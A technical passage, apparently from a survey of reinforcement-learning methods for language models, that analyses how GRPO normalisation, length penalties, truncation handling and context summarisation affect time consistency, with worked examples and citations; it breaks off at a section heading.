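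Division preserves the optimum when each response earns a 0/1 score independently of the others, but it can change the optimum when scores are graded and groups are small. With two responses, division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Suppose one way of answering always scores 0.6, and another scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.7, but loses 60% of comparisons with the first, so training in pairs favours the worse one. The optimum can also move when the reward depends on the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a diversity bonus that keeps two answers in use. In groups of four, division moves the predicted balance between them from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695.

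### KL penalties before normalisation

A trainer that subtracts the KL penalty from the score before normalising divides both by the same number. Let $K$ be the KL divergence on a prompt and $\tilde{\sigma}$ the standard deviation of the penalized scores. Yao and colleagues derive the expected update in large groups:

$$\frac{\nabla p - \beta\nabla K}{\tilde{\sigma}}.$$

They compare this with the objective $2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \beta K$, in which the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ applies to the success rate but not to the penalty. Relative to that objective, normalising after the subtraction makes the penalty too strong by a factor that varies between prompts and over training. With a small $\beta$ and a success rate of 1%, this factor is about 10. The two agree only if the function of the success rate is linear.

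However, the update for a single prompt points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so putting the penalty here does not by itself make the goal inconsistent within an episode. Yao and colleagues also object that it gives every token in a response the same penalty, but this, like sharing the score, adds noise without biasing the gradient.

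The denominator causes a more serious problem. Suppose four responses are all correct, their summed log-ratios to the reference policy are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and $\beta = 0.01$. The penalized scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group, but normalising these scores gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A $\beta$ a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages. When all responses in a group have the same outcome reward, reducing $\beta$ therefore doesn't weaken the penalty's effect on the advantages.

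The problem gets worse as training succeeds. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, every response to a prompt has the same penalized score, so the standard deviation of the scores is zero. Close to the optimum, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain, so the advantages don't shrink as they should.

Yao and colleagues, who used groups of five in all their runs, take the runs' collapse as confirming their argument about the non-linear goal. The collapse is not evidence of preference reversal, and the vanishing standard deviation is at least as plausible a cause as the non-linear goal. A run that subtracted the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation would help to tell the two causes apart.

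### Dividing by response length

The original GRPO loss also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, that weight is −0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among incorrect ones.

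The implied goal has a simple form. Leave out the standard deviation, and let $p$ be the group's mean score, held fixed during the update. The trainer is then maximizing the average of $(R-p)/L$, where $L$ is the length of the response. For a route with success rate $q$ and a fixed length, the value is

$$\frac{q-p}{L}.$$

The trainer divides both the reward and the baseline by length, so the baseline affects the goal. Under that goal, routes that succeed more often than average should be short, and those that succeed less often should be long.

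This changes the goal but keeps it consistent, because for a given $p$, $(R-p)/L$ is a fixed function of the finished text, so the proof for final rewards applies. In the earlier choice at token 5,000, the model could write 100 more tokens with a 0.6 chance of success or 1,000 more with a 0.9 chance. If $p$ is 0.5, the short route is worth 0.1/5.1, or 0.020, per thousand tokens, and the long one 0.4/6, or 0.067. These values are the same whether the trainer calculates them at the start or at the branch. The goal does drift between updates as $p$ changes.

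Consistency fails if the trainer cuts the episode at the branch and divides the resumed segment's advantage by that segment's length. With the same baseline, the short route then scores 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the long route scores 0.4/1 = 0.4, so the preference reverses.

The multi-turn loss of He and colleagues divides in this way. Every turn receives the advantage of the whole episode, but the trainer divides each turn's total by that turn's own length, and then by the number of turns. A later turn's length has no effect on the weights used to update an earlier turn, so those updates favour whichever later turn brings the most success. The later turn's length does affect the weights in its own update. If the two routes above were alternative ways to write the last turn, updates to earlier turns would favour the long one, while updates to the last turn would favour the short one. How much this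 matters depends on how widely turn lengths vary.

Evidence for the length bias comes mainly from wrong answers. Responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many observers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length may explain part of the growth. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out both divisions, stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. Because Dr. GRPO removes both at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Samineni and colleagues found a related pattern in filtered supervised training, where models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct ones.

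An audit should check the code as well as the algorithm's name. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all divide by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that developers carried the practice over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

### Pass@k objectives

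Developers often let a model attempt a problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of this in $k$ independent attempts, called pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and its slope is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Pass@k gives most weight to hard prompts and hardly any to easy ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe an unbiased way to train on it, which multiplies each response's advantage by an estimate of the chance that $k-1$ other attempts would all fail. They also show that another method, which modifies GRPO's advantages directly, climbs the arcsine of the square root of pass@k instead, multiplied by $2/k$.

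Like the arcsine, pass@k rises with $p$, so it stays consistent when groups are formed only at prompts, and the best unrestricted policy is the same. When groups are formed at branches, pass@k can conflict more than the arcsine does. With $k=4$, its slope is 0.5 at a success rate of 0.5 and 2.92 at a success rate of 0.1. In the tool example, the change raises pass@4 from the prompt by about 0.007 but lowers the average over the two branches by about 0.034.

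The better calculation depends on how people will use the model. If each of the four attempts starts from the prompt, an unlucky tool result in one attempt may not recur in the next, and the calculation from the prompt is right. If the system saves its state after the tool result and retries from there, all four attempts share that result, and the average over branches is right. If the calculation used in training doesn't match how the system retries in deployment, the model is trained for a different goal from the one it is used for.

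Shared parameters also create conflicts between pass@k and pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that an update can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1. This requires some prompts where improving performance lowers average pass@1. If pass@k gives these prompts enough extra weight, its gradient conflicts with the pass@1 gradient, and a larger $k$ makes this more likely.

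An objective that stops rising before the success rate $p$ reaches 1 can be time-inconsistent even without shared parameters or a KL penalty. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider bonuses that keep some probability on wrong answers to encourage exploration. Suppose the objective is $p$ plus the entropy of the success-or-failure outcome, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is about 73%. If the prompt leads to two equally likely branches, a policy that succeeds 98% of the time in one and 48% in the other is optimal from the prompt, because its average is 73%. But when the same objective is applied from the first branch, the optimal success rate there is 73%, so the policy's 98% is too high.

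## Length caps and truncated episodes

A group-relative advantage requires a score for every response, but a response that reaches the maximum length often stops before its final answer. Trainers handle such responses in several ways, one of which breaks time consistency. The next step is therefore to find the maximum length and how the trainer handles responses that reach it.

A length cap alone does not cause time inconsistency. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) models generation as a decision process whose horizon is the token budget. If the budget ends at the same token throughout an episode, it is a fixed lifetime. If truncated text scores zero, the score is still a fixed function of the text, so the proof for final rewards applies. The best action can change sharply near the cap, but a plan made at the prompt would already include that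 change. For example, the plan may be to check the answer if 5,000 tokens are left and to write down a guess if only 50 are left.

### Knowing how much room is left

An agent can follow such a plan only if it can tell how close the deadline is. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a task in which the agent can wait, earning nothing, or jump. Jumping earns 1 but lands the agent in a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step, so the agent should wait until the last step to jump. If its input doesn't include the time, it can't distinguish the last step from the others and must follow the same rule at every step. In an episode of ten steps, the best such rule is never to jump. Waiting nine steps and then jumping remains the best plan under the objective throughout the episode, but the agent lacks the information to carry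 it out.

Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can work out the remaining time from the elapsed time if the limit never varies. A language model's prefix shows how many tokens it has written, so the model can learn a constant cap from experience. It cannot anticipate the cutoff if the cap varies without notice, or if the limit is in seconds and nothing in the prefix shows the time.

A model that keeps its full prefix has consistent preferences even when the prompt doesn't state the length cap. Suppose the cap is equally likely to be 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. At token 7,000, the model can answer with a 0.5 chance of success, or think for 3,000 more tokens and answer with a 0.8 chance if it isn't cut off. Thinking longer has only a 0.4 chance of success overall, because half the time the cap ends the episode before the model answers, so the model should answer now. A plan made at the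 prompt would make the same choice, so no preference reverses. If the prompt stated the cap, the model could choose correctly each time and would succeed 65% of the time from that point instead of 50%.

A hidden deadline also makes learning harder. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks with and without the remaining time in its input. Including the time improved performance and stability. Training often diverged without it when the discount factor was 1, the usual setting for outcome rewards. Without the time, the critic was trained on large returns after a state in one episode and small returns after the same state in another.

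### Caps that change between runs

Some developers raise the cap in stages. In the last example, the model should answer at token 7,000 if it knows that the cap is 8,000, and keep thinking if the cap is 16,000. Raising the cap between stages changes the best action at that prefix. But within each stage, the ranking at token 7,000 matches the ranking at the prompt, so this is a change of goal between stages, not a reversal.

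Training under a tight cap can still help after the cap is raised. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose mathematics training used caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens in turn. During the first stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. The 16K stage then raised accuracy to 56.7%, while a run that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. The developers conjecture that the tight cap taught the model to reason concisely. Extending the first stage from 1,200 steps to 2,300 did not help further.

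A length cap can do more harm if it differs between training and deployment. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of 300 steps and included the remaining time in its input. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued.

Language models trained with a length cap usually learn to write shorter responses. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) counted truncated responses as wrong. Training with a cap of 8,192 tokens improved token efficiency by 71%, but a cap of 4,096 lowered accuracy on AIME by 9.7 points. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a 2,048-token budget gained 2.5 points on problems where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lost 5.9 points on problems where it had used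 between 2,048 and 4,095. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a general trade-off between accuracy within the budget and the ability to benefit from more tokens at test time.

Raising the length cap at deployment may not let truncated responses finish. When *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit from 32K to 64K tokens for a small reasoning model, the truncation rate hardly changed.

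### Zero, a penalty or an estimate

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) separates three outcomes under a token budget: the model finishes with a correct answer (with probability $c$), finishes with a wrong one ($w$), or doesn't finish ($u$). If unfinished and wrong responses both score zero, the goal is to maximize $c$.

Some trainers give truncation a lower reward than a wrong answer. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to fix software bugs, gives −1 when the cap cuts off a single response mid-generation. An agent that runs out of context after a real attempt gets 0, the ordinary score for failure. The developers reason that a cut-off response gives no evidence about the agent's ability to fix the bug, whereas penalizing a real attempt for running out of context would discourage exploration.

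*DAPO* (2025) uses a graded penalty. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. Above 16,384 tokens, the trainer adds

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096},$$

where $L$ is the response's length. The penalty reaches −1 at the hard cap of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and a truncated response with no answer earns −2, less than a short wrong answer. Like other fixed length penalties, this one changes the goal but keeps it consistent. It can pay the model to stop early with a guess.

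A trainer with a critic can instead credit a truncated episode with the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. If the critic gives an unfinished response a 0.7 chance of success, the trainer uses 0.7 as its return. This trains the model to succeed as if there were no cap, which is right if the cap exists only to save compute during training and wrong if it will also apply in deployment. With this method, Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

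The method may work less well for text. A hopping robot at step 200 is in much the same position as at step 20, so the critic has been trained on what follows. But a text prefix at the cap is longer than any prefix whose continuation was in the critic's training data. The critic's mistakes there are estimation errors and don't make the goal inconsistent.

### Excluding truncated episodes

The remaining treatment, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. Suppose the trainer also leaves them out of the baseline. Let $f = c + w$ be the chance of finishing, and let $F$ be 1 for a finished response and 0 for a truncated one. In a large group, the baseline is the accuracy among finished responses, $c/f$, and the expected update is

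$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[F\left(R-\frac{c}{f}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla c - \frac{c}{f}\,\nabla f = f\,\nabla\!\left(\frac{c}{f}\right).$$

Training therefore raises $c/f$, the accuracy among finished episodes, where $c$ is the overall success rate and $f$ is the fraction of episodes that finish. The overall success rate is an average over branches, and when the branching is random, chance alone determines the weights. The ratio $c/f$ instead weights each branch by how often the model finishes there, which depends on the policy.

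Suppose an episode is equally likely to reach X or Y. At Y, the model always finishes, with accuracy 0.2. At X, it can either always finish, with accuracy 0.6, or finish 10% of the time, with accuracy 0.9 when it does. From the start, the first option is better, because accuracy among finished episodes is (0.3 + 0.1)/1 = 0.40 with the first and (0.045 + 0.1)/0.55 = 0.26 with the second. Once the model is at X, the second option is better, at 0.9 against 0.6. The table compares this reversal with the other treatments. The critic's estimate in the table assumes that the unfinished responses at X would also have been right 90% of the time.

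| Treatment of a truncated episode | First option, from the start | Second option, from the start | First option, at X | Second option, at X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 0.40 | 0.145 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Score of −1 | 0.40 | −0.305 | 0.6 | −0.81 |
| Accurate critic's estimate | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Exclusion | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The reversal happens because the average computed from the start includes the poor answers from Y, while the average computed at X does not. Finishing often at X with accuracy 0.6 therefore raises the average from the start, but at X it gives a lower average than the second option. This conflict requires neither shared parameters nor a KL penalty, unlike the conflicts that the arcsine causes. Like them, it affects training only if the trainer forms groups at X as well as at the prompt.

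Accuracy among finished episodes is a questionable goal even when evaluated from the prompt, because it rewards a model for running past the cap whenever its answer would probably be wrong. If the model could also avoid finishing at Y, it would maximize this ratio by doing so and taking the second option at X. The ratio would then be 0.9, but the model would finish only 5% of episodes, so only 4.5% of all episodes would end in a correct answer.

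Common software doesn't implement exactly this version. TRL, an open training library, leaves exclusion off by default (Hugging Face, *GRPO Trainer* documentation). Switching it on removes truncated responses from the loss but keeps their scores in the group's mean and standard deviation (Hugging Face, *grpo_trainer.py*). *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, also keeps truncated responses in the advantage calculation.

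If truncated responses score zero, the baseline in this version is $c$ instead of $c/f$, and before any division by the standard deviation the expected update becomes

$$\nabla c - c\,\nabla f = e^{f}\,\nabla\!\left(c\,e^{-f}\right).$$

The implied goal, $c\,e^{-f}$, still penalises finishing, but less strongly. In the example, the first option scores higher both from the start (0.147 against 0.084) and at X (0.221 against 0.081). In other cases, the ranking can still reverse between the start and X. Suppose the model always finishes with a wrong answer at Y, and at X it can either always finish with accuracy 0.9 or finish 80% of the time and always be right when it does. The first option scores slightly higher from the start (0.166 against 0.163), but the second scores higher at X (0.359 against 0.331). An auditor therefore has to check both how the code computes the baseline and whether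 it masks truncated responses.

### What exclusion gains and costs

Developers have a reasonable motive for excluding truncated responses. A truncated response may contain sound reasoning, and *DAPO* warns that penalizing it for length alone can confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. If the cap is temporary, a penalty also teaches the model to be briefer than the developer will later want. Accuracy among finished responses would equal accuracy without a cap if truncation were unrelated to correctness, but in practice the two differ because hard problems tend to need longer responses.

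The measured benefits of excluding truncated responses are largest when the cap is tight. In *DAPO*, exclusion raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. After another change, adding the graded penalty raised it from 38% to 41%. These gains may depend on the order in which the developers added the techniques. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares exclusion with a negative reward at every training stage. Exclusion helped clearly at a cap of 8K tokens, where about 30% of responses initially hit the cap, helped less at 16K, and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, it scored lower than the negative reward, with 62.3% against 63.5% on AIME 2025 and 45.1% against 48.0% on a set of programming problems. The model trained without exclusion also remained ahead when both models could write up to 64K tokens.

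*Part I* (2025), subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern, in which excluding truncated responses helped substantially at 8K but little at 20K. Its explanation is that the 8K cap cuts off many responses while their reasoning is still productive, whereas many of the responses truncated at 20K repeat themselves and would never end. Exclusion also lowered the proportion of truncated responses that were stuck in such loops, which *Part I* interprets as the model learning when to stop. But this proportion would also fall if more of the sound responses ran past the cap, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model learned this.

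Other results fit the concern that excluding truncated responses does too little to discourage running over the cap. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested several masks at an 8K cap. With a mask applied before the advantage calculation, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, as the ratio predicts, and response length fell more slowly. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open replications, the Skywork developers saw no improvement in later scaling and decided against masking. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the share of truncated responses masked while training coding models. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the cap, and performance rose quickly before declining. Performance rose more slowly with less masking but reached a higher peak.

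Exclusion can also remove most of the training data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good responses hit the cap. Masking them left too few responses in each group to differ in score, so the advantages collapsed and the reward stopped improving. The developers fixed this by raising the cap. Scoring truncated responses as zero might not have helped, because if every response in a group stops before its answer, all the advantages are still zero. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) avoids this by putting several problems in one prompt, so a truncated response can still earn credit for the problems it completed. This works only if the trainer keeps truncated responses in the loss.

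### Do models pace themselves to a stated budget?

Models adapt to a fixed cap. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit a 3,072-token cap early in training, and the share then fell quickly. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced truncation at a 32K cap from 22.55% to 6.54%, while the average response shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. But a model can achieve this by writing less in general, whereas pacing requires it to adjust the length of its response to the available budget.

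In *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford University course report, Singh trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a time budget. Each prompt stated a budget of between 1 and 40 seconds, and after every block of up to 128 tokens the model saw the elapsed and remaining time on a simulated clock. All responses in a group had the same budget, so that none would score better merely because it had more time. Before training, the model's answering time correlated with its budget at 0.79, but it solved only 15% of the puzzles. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 55% and reduced the correlation to −0.01. The model gave no answer on 42% of the puzzles.

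Singh deliberately let the model continue after its budget ran out and scored late answers as highly as punctual ones, so ignoring the budget was the best policy for that reward. The result therefore doesn't show that outcome rewards destroy pacing to an enforced cap. The rewards that included timing are more informative. A small bonus for punctuality left accuracy at 50% with no pacing, while a bonus twice as large restored the correlation to 0.90 but lowered accuracy to 17%. None of the rewards tested produced both strong pacing and high accuracy. Singh ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

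Training can improve how a model paces itself under a tight token budget. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) gave a model several problems to solve with one shared token budget. The untrained model spent most of its tokens on the earlier problems. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it kept more of the budget for the later ones. It still sometimes underestimated how many tokens a problem would need and ran out before answering the last one.

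## Summaries and forgotten context

A trainer can also handle a length limit by shortening the context and continuing the episode. The model then acts without seeing everything that came before, so the proof for the ideal case, which used the full prefix as the state, no longer covers the run. The next step is to list what the model can no longer see.

*SUMONE* (2026) distinguishes methods that remove or mask parts of the input, such as old tool outputs, from methods in which the agent or a separate model writes a summary. These methods are usually meant to reduce cost. SUMONE's summarizer, a model with 2 billion parameters, cut the cost of tasks on two benchmarks by 70% and lowered performance by 0.04. *ECHO* (2026) keeps the latest three turns plus memories of up to eight earlier ones, each linked to the turn it came from. Some chat formats also delete a model's reasoning after each turn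 and keep only its answers.

### Where the proof fails

The proof compared two policies that differ after one prefix and agree everywhere else. A model can follow such policies only if its visible context distinguishes that prefix from others. When several histories leave the same visible context, any rule for that context applies after all of them.

Suppose an agent opens a ticket with instructions to restart a server. The ticket names the staging server in 60% of episodes and the production server in 40%. The agent does other work first, and the surrounding software masks the ticket before the restart. The table gives the chance of success for two rules the agent could follow once the ticket is masked.

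| Rule | From the start | After reading a production ticket | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restart staging | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always restart production | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The ranking of the agent's available rules reverses when it reads a production ticket and reverses again when the ticket disappears, even though the only reward is an undiscounted final score. With its full history, the agent could follow a better plan, restarting whichever server the ticket names, and this plan ranks first throughout. Masking makes that plan unavailable, and the ranking of the remaining rules changes from one point to another.

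Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan (1994) established the general result in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. An agent that sees the full state always has a policy that is best from every state, but an agent that acts only on its current observation may have no policy that is best at every observation. In the example, no rule for the masked context is best after both tickets.

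Forgetting doesn't break time consistency if the forgotten history affects neither later tool results nor the score. For example, an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents can forget a document and find it again, and the right answer depends only on the question, which it can still see. Histories with the same visible context then lead to the same ranking of future plans, which is Pitis's condition for treating them as one state. However, a context restarted from a summary often doesn't show how many steps the agent has taken, so the agent may lose track of its deadline.

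### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a case in which an agent forgets its own actions. A driver on a road with two exits that look the same cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1.

If the driver must choose one action for both exits, his best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now seems to be worth half of 0 plus half of 4, which is 2, so he wants to abandon the plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. But his estimate depends on the plan he is abandoning, because a driver who leaves at every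 exit must be at the first one, where leaving is worth nothing.

The driver can do better by choosing at random. If he leaves with probability $q$ at each exit, the plan is worth

$$4q(1-q) + (1-q)^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 1/3$, with a value of $4/3$. He has to draw afresh at each exit. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish this from drawing a complete plan once at the outset, which could only give him a mixture of always leaving (worth 0) and always continuing (worth 1).

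The random plan can also seem to need revision. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so when he is at an exit, he should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he could now choose a new probability of exiting, to use here and at any later exit, keeping $q = 1/3$ would seem to be worth 1.6 and raising it to 2/3 would seem to be worth 1.8. But a driver who always used 2/3 would earn only 1 on average.

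Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but there is no inconsistency. On their account, the driver controls only what he does at the present exit and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Leaving now is then worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. Since the two values are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), explain that they originally aimed to expose weaknesses in the usual model of such decisions.

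Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later worked out which beliefs fit each view of what the driver's choice controls. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues restate these results in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). If the driver's choice affects only the present exit, he should weight each exit by how often he visits it, as in the calculation that gave 3/5. This pairs causal decision theory with a rule for beliefs called generalized thirding. If he instead treats his choice as evidence that he chooses the same way at both exits, he should count each trip once, however many exits he reaches on it. This pairs evidential decision theory with generalized double halving, and here it gives the original formula and $q = 1/3$. Neither pairing gives him a reason to abandon the best plan made at the start. The false gain from 1.6 to 1.8 appears when he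 uses the beliefs from the first pairing but assumes that his choice also determines what he does at a later exit.

In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs an exception in which the best initial plan is not the best one when the agent acts. The exception requires an agent whose sets of indistinguishable situations overlap. A language model's sets do not overlap, because each history leaves exactly one visible context.

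### Which standpoint training takes

Policy-gradient training maximizes expected score from the start of the episode, and its updates correspond to the causal pairing. Let $U$ be the expected score, $F(c)$ the average number of times per episode that the model meets visible context $c$, and $Q(a,c)$ the value of choosing $a$ there once, with thirding beliefs and the same policy everywhere else. Tewolde and colleagues show that, for contexts the model reaches,

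$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi(a\mid c)} = F(c)\,Q(a,c).$$

For the driver who always continues, $F$ is 2, leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so the slopes are 4 and 2. Moving one percentage point of probability from continuing to leaving raises the plan's value by about 0.02. The calculation that leaving is worth 2 is therefore a good guide to a small change, but not to a switch to always leaving. Gradient training takes small steps, and the two slopes become equal at $q = 1/3$.

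For the same reason, training in the ticket example favors the choice that is best when judged from the start. Updates at the masked context average over both kinds of ticket in proportion to how often they occur, so the model learns to restart staging.

Training can also stop at a poor policy. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which an agent chooses left, centre or right twice, with the same information both times. To earn 5, it must choose left, then right, and then make the correct last move. An agent that always chooses centre earns nothing and cannot gain by changing one choice, so the gradient is zero. Choosing left or right at random would earn 5/4 on average. This is a learning failure, because the random policy scores higher on the objective throughout training.

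The result also assumes that the trainer computes each token's probability from the context the model saw. If the model acted on a summary but the trainer uses the full history, the trainer computes the gradient for a different policy. *AutoCompact* (2026) avoids this by starting a new training sequence wherever the software rewrites the context.

The decoding method can also lower a model's reward. Tewolde and colleagues note that a single agent with perfect recall never needs to act at random to do as well as possible, but one with imperfect recall may. Developers train models by sampling tokens, but some deploy them to pick the most probable token every time. With that decoding, a trained driver would always continue and earn 1 instead of an average of 4/3.

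### Has the agent already acted?

An agent can end up in the driver's position after compaction. Suppose it has to raise the prices in a shop's database once and then finish. The software compacts the context after each action, and the summary includes the task but not whether the agent has already raised the prices. Finishing immediately scores 0, and raising the prices once before finishing scores 1. Raising them twice ends the episode with a score of 0.25, because staff can repair some of the damage.

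These payoffs are the driver's divided by four, with raising prices in place of continuing and finishing in place of leaving. The best policy raises prices with probability 2/3 and has an expected score of 1/3. If the summary included a note that the update was done, the agent could score 1 every time. If a double update scores 0, every deterministic policy fails, and the best random policy succeeds a quarter of the time.

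Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured how often missing records lead to repeated actions. They took 300 compacted histories from CodeGym, a set of tasks that an agent solves through function calls. One version of each history kept the latest completed call and its result, and the other omitted them. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

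Over whole episodes, 29.0% of runs with the full history repeated at least one call and got the same result. That share rose to 57.3% when the model summarized its history at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% at 2,048. These figures exclude repeated calls that return a new result, so they miss some harmful cases, such as a second payment with a new receipt number.

Even when summaries explicitly listed past calls, agents repeated calls in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. In a quarter of the compacted runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. These agents fail to use information they have, which is a learning error. Chen and colleagues reduced the repetition by training on pairs made from the model's own runs. Each pair contained a repeated call and the first later action that broke the loop. The share of runs with repeats fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely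 changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Runs with repeats fail more often than others, but these results suggest that repetition is partly a symptom of a run that is already going badly.

### Deleted reasoning

When a chat format deletes reasoning between turns, the model's context still contains its earlier actions but not the reasons for them. In Fox and colleagues' terms, the model is forgetful because it has lost an earlier observation or outcome, but it is not absent-minded because it can still tell which decisions it has already made.

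Past actions carry some information about the deleted reasons. Suppose library A is unsuitable in 30% of projects. The model always chooses library B when its reasoning shows that A is unsuitable, and otherwise picks A or B with equal probability. If it later sees only that it chose B, the chance that A is unsuitable is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.35)$, or 46%. A model that ignored this evidence would switch to A too often. One sentence of explanation in the visible answer would remove the doubt, and an outcome reward gives the model an incentive to write it if later turns depend on it.

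Reasoning can also disappear within a single answer. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the software cuts the reasoning whenever the current window reaches a set length, such as 4,096 tokens. It keeps the last 128 tokens and replaces the rest with a summary written by a second model. Training updates only the summarizer, so the model that does the reasoning cannot learn to write reasoning that is easier to summarize, or to rely less on details that the summaries tend to lose.

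### Training the summary as an action

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, train one model both to act and to summarize. Their method, SUPO, runs an episode as follows:

1. The model works as usual, and its outputs and the tool results accumulate in the context.
2. When the context passes a length threshold, the software adds an instruction to summarize.
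3. The model writes a summary.
4. The context restarts with only the original prompt and the summary, and the model continues.

An episode ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or summaries, and it is scored 1 or 0. Two summaries divide an episode into three segments. Lu and colleagues prove that the policy gradient is the sum of the segments' ordinary gradients, each weighted by the final score. SUPO therefore computes one group-relative advantage for the episode and assigns it to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. *AutoCompact* does the same and also lets the model decide when to summarize.

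In Lu and colleagues' mathematical model, the next tool result depends only on the visible context and the model's latest output. The visible context, together with the count of steps and summaries, is therefore a complete state, and a summary is an action like any other. The proof for the ideal case still applies, with visible contexts in place of prefixes. But real tools often have their own memory. In one CodeGym task, the model compares pairs of students' heights, and each successful comparison adds 1 to a counter. Before training, a sample summary included the count so far but not which pairs the model had compared. After training, the summary also included the last pair compared and the next one due, the kind of record the agent in the price example lacked.

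The table shows accuracy on 128 CodeGym problems and on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark.

| Method | CodeGym | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without summaries | 44.5% | 39.0% |
| SUPO | 47.7% | 53.0% |
| SUPO, unfinished episodes kept in the loss | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| SUPO, group statistics taken over segments | 42.1% | 49.0% |

On CodeGym, both methods had 32,000 tokens in total, but SUPO's context held at most about 4,000 at once. SUPO solved four more problems than GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO had three times as much total context as GRPO, so its larger gain reflects extra room to search as well as good summaries. The same applies to a later result in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where SUPO scored 55.0% with 320,000 total tokens and GRPO scored 48.0% with 32,000.

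SUPO leaves episodes that hit a limit out of the loss but keeps their scores in the group's mean. This weakens the incentive to finish, as it does with truncated responses. Lu and colleagues exclude these episodes because penalizing long failures can teach the model to stop summarizing. Without the exclusion, the model's use of summaries collapsed during training, as did its success in episodes with summaries.

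### When every segment ends with the reward

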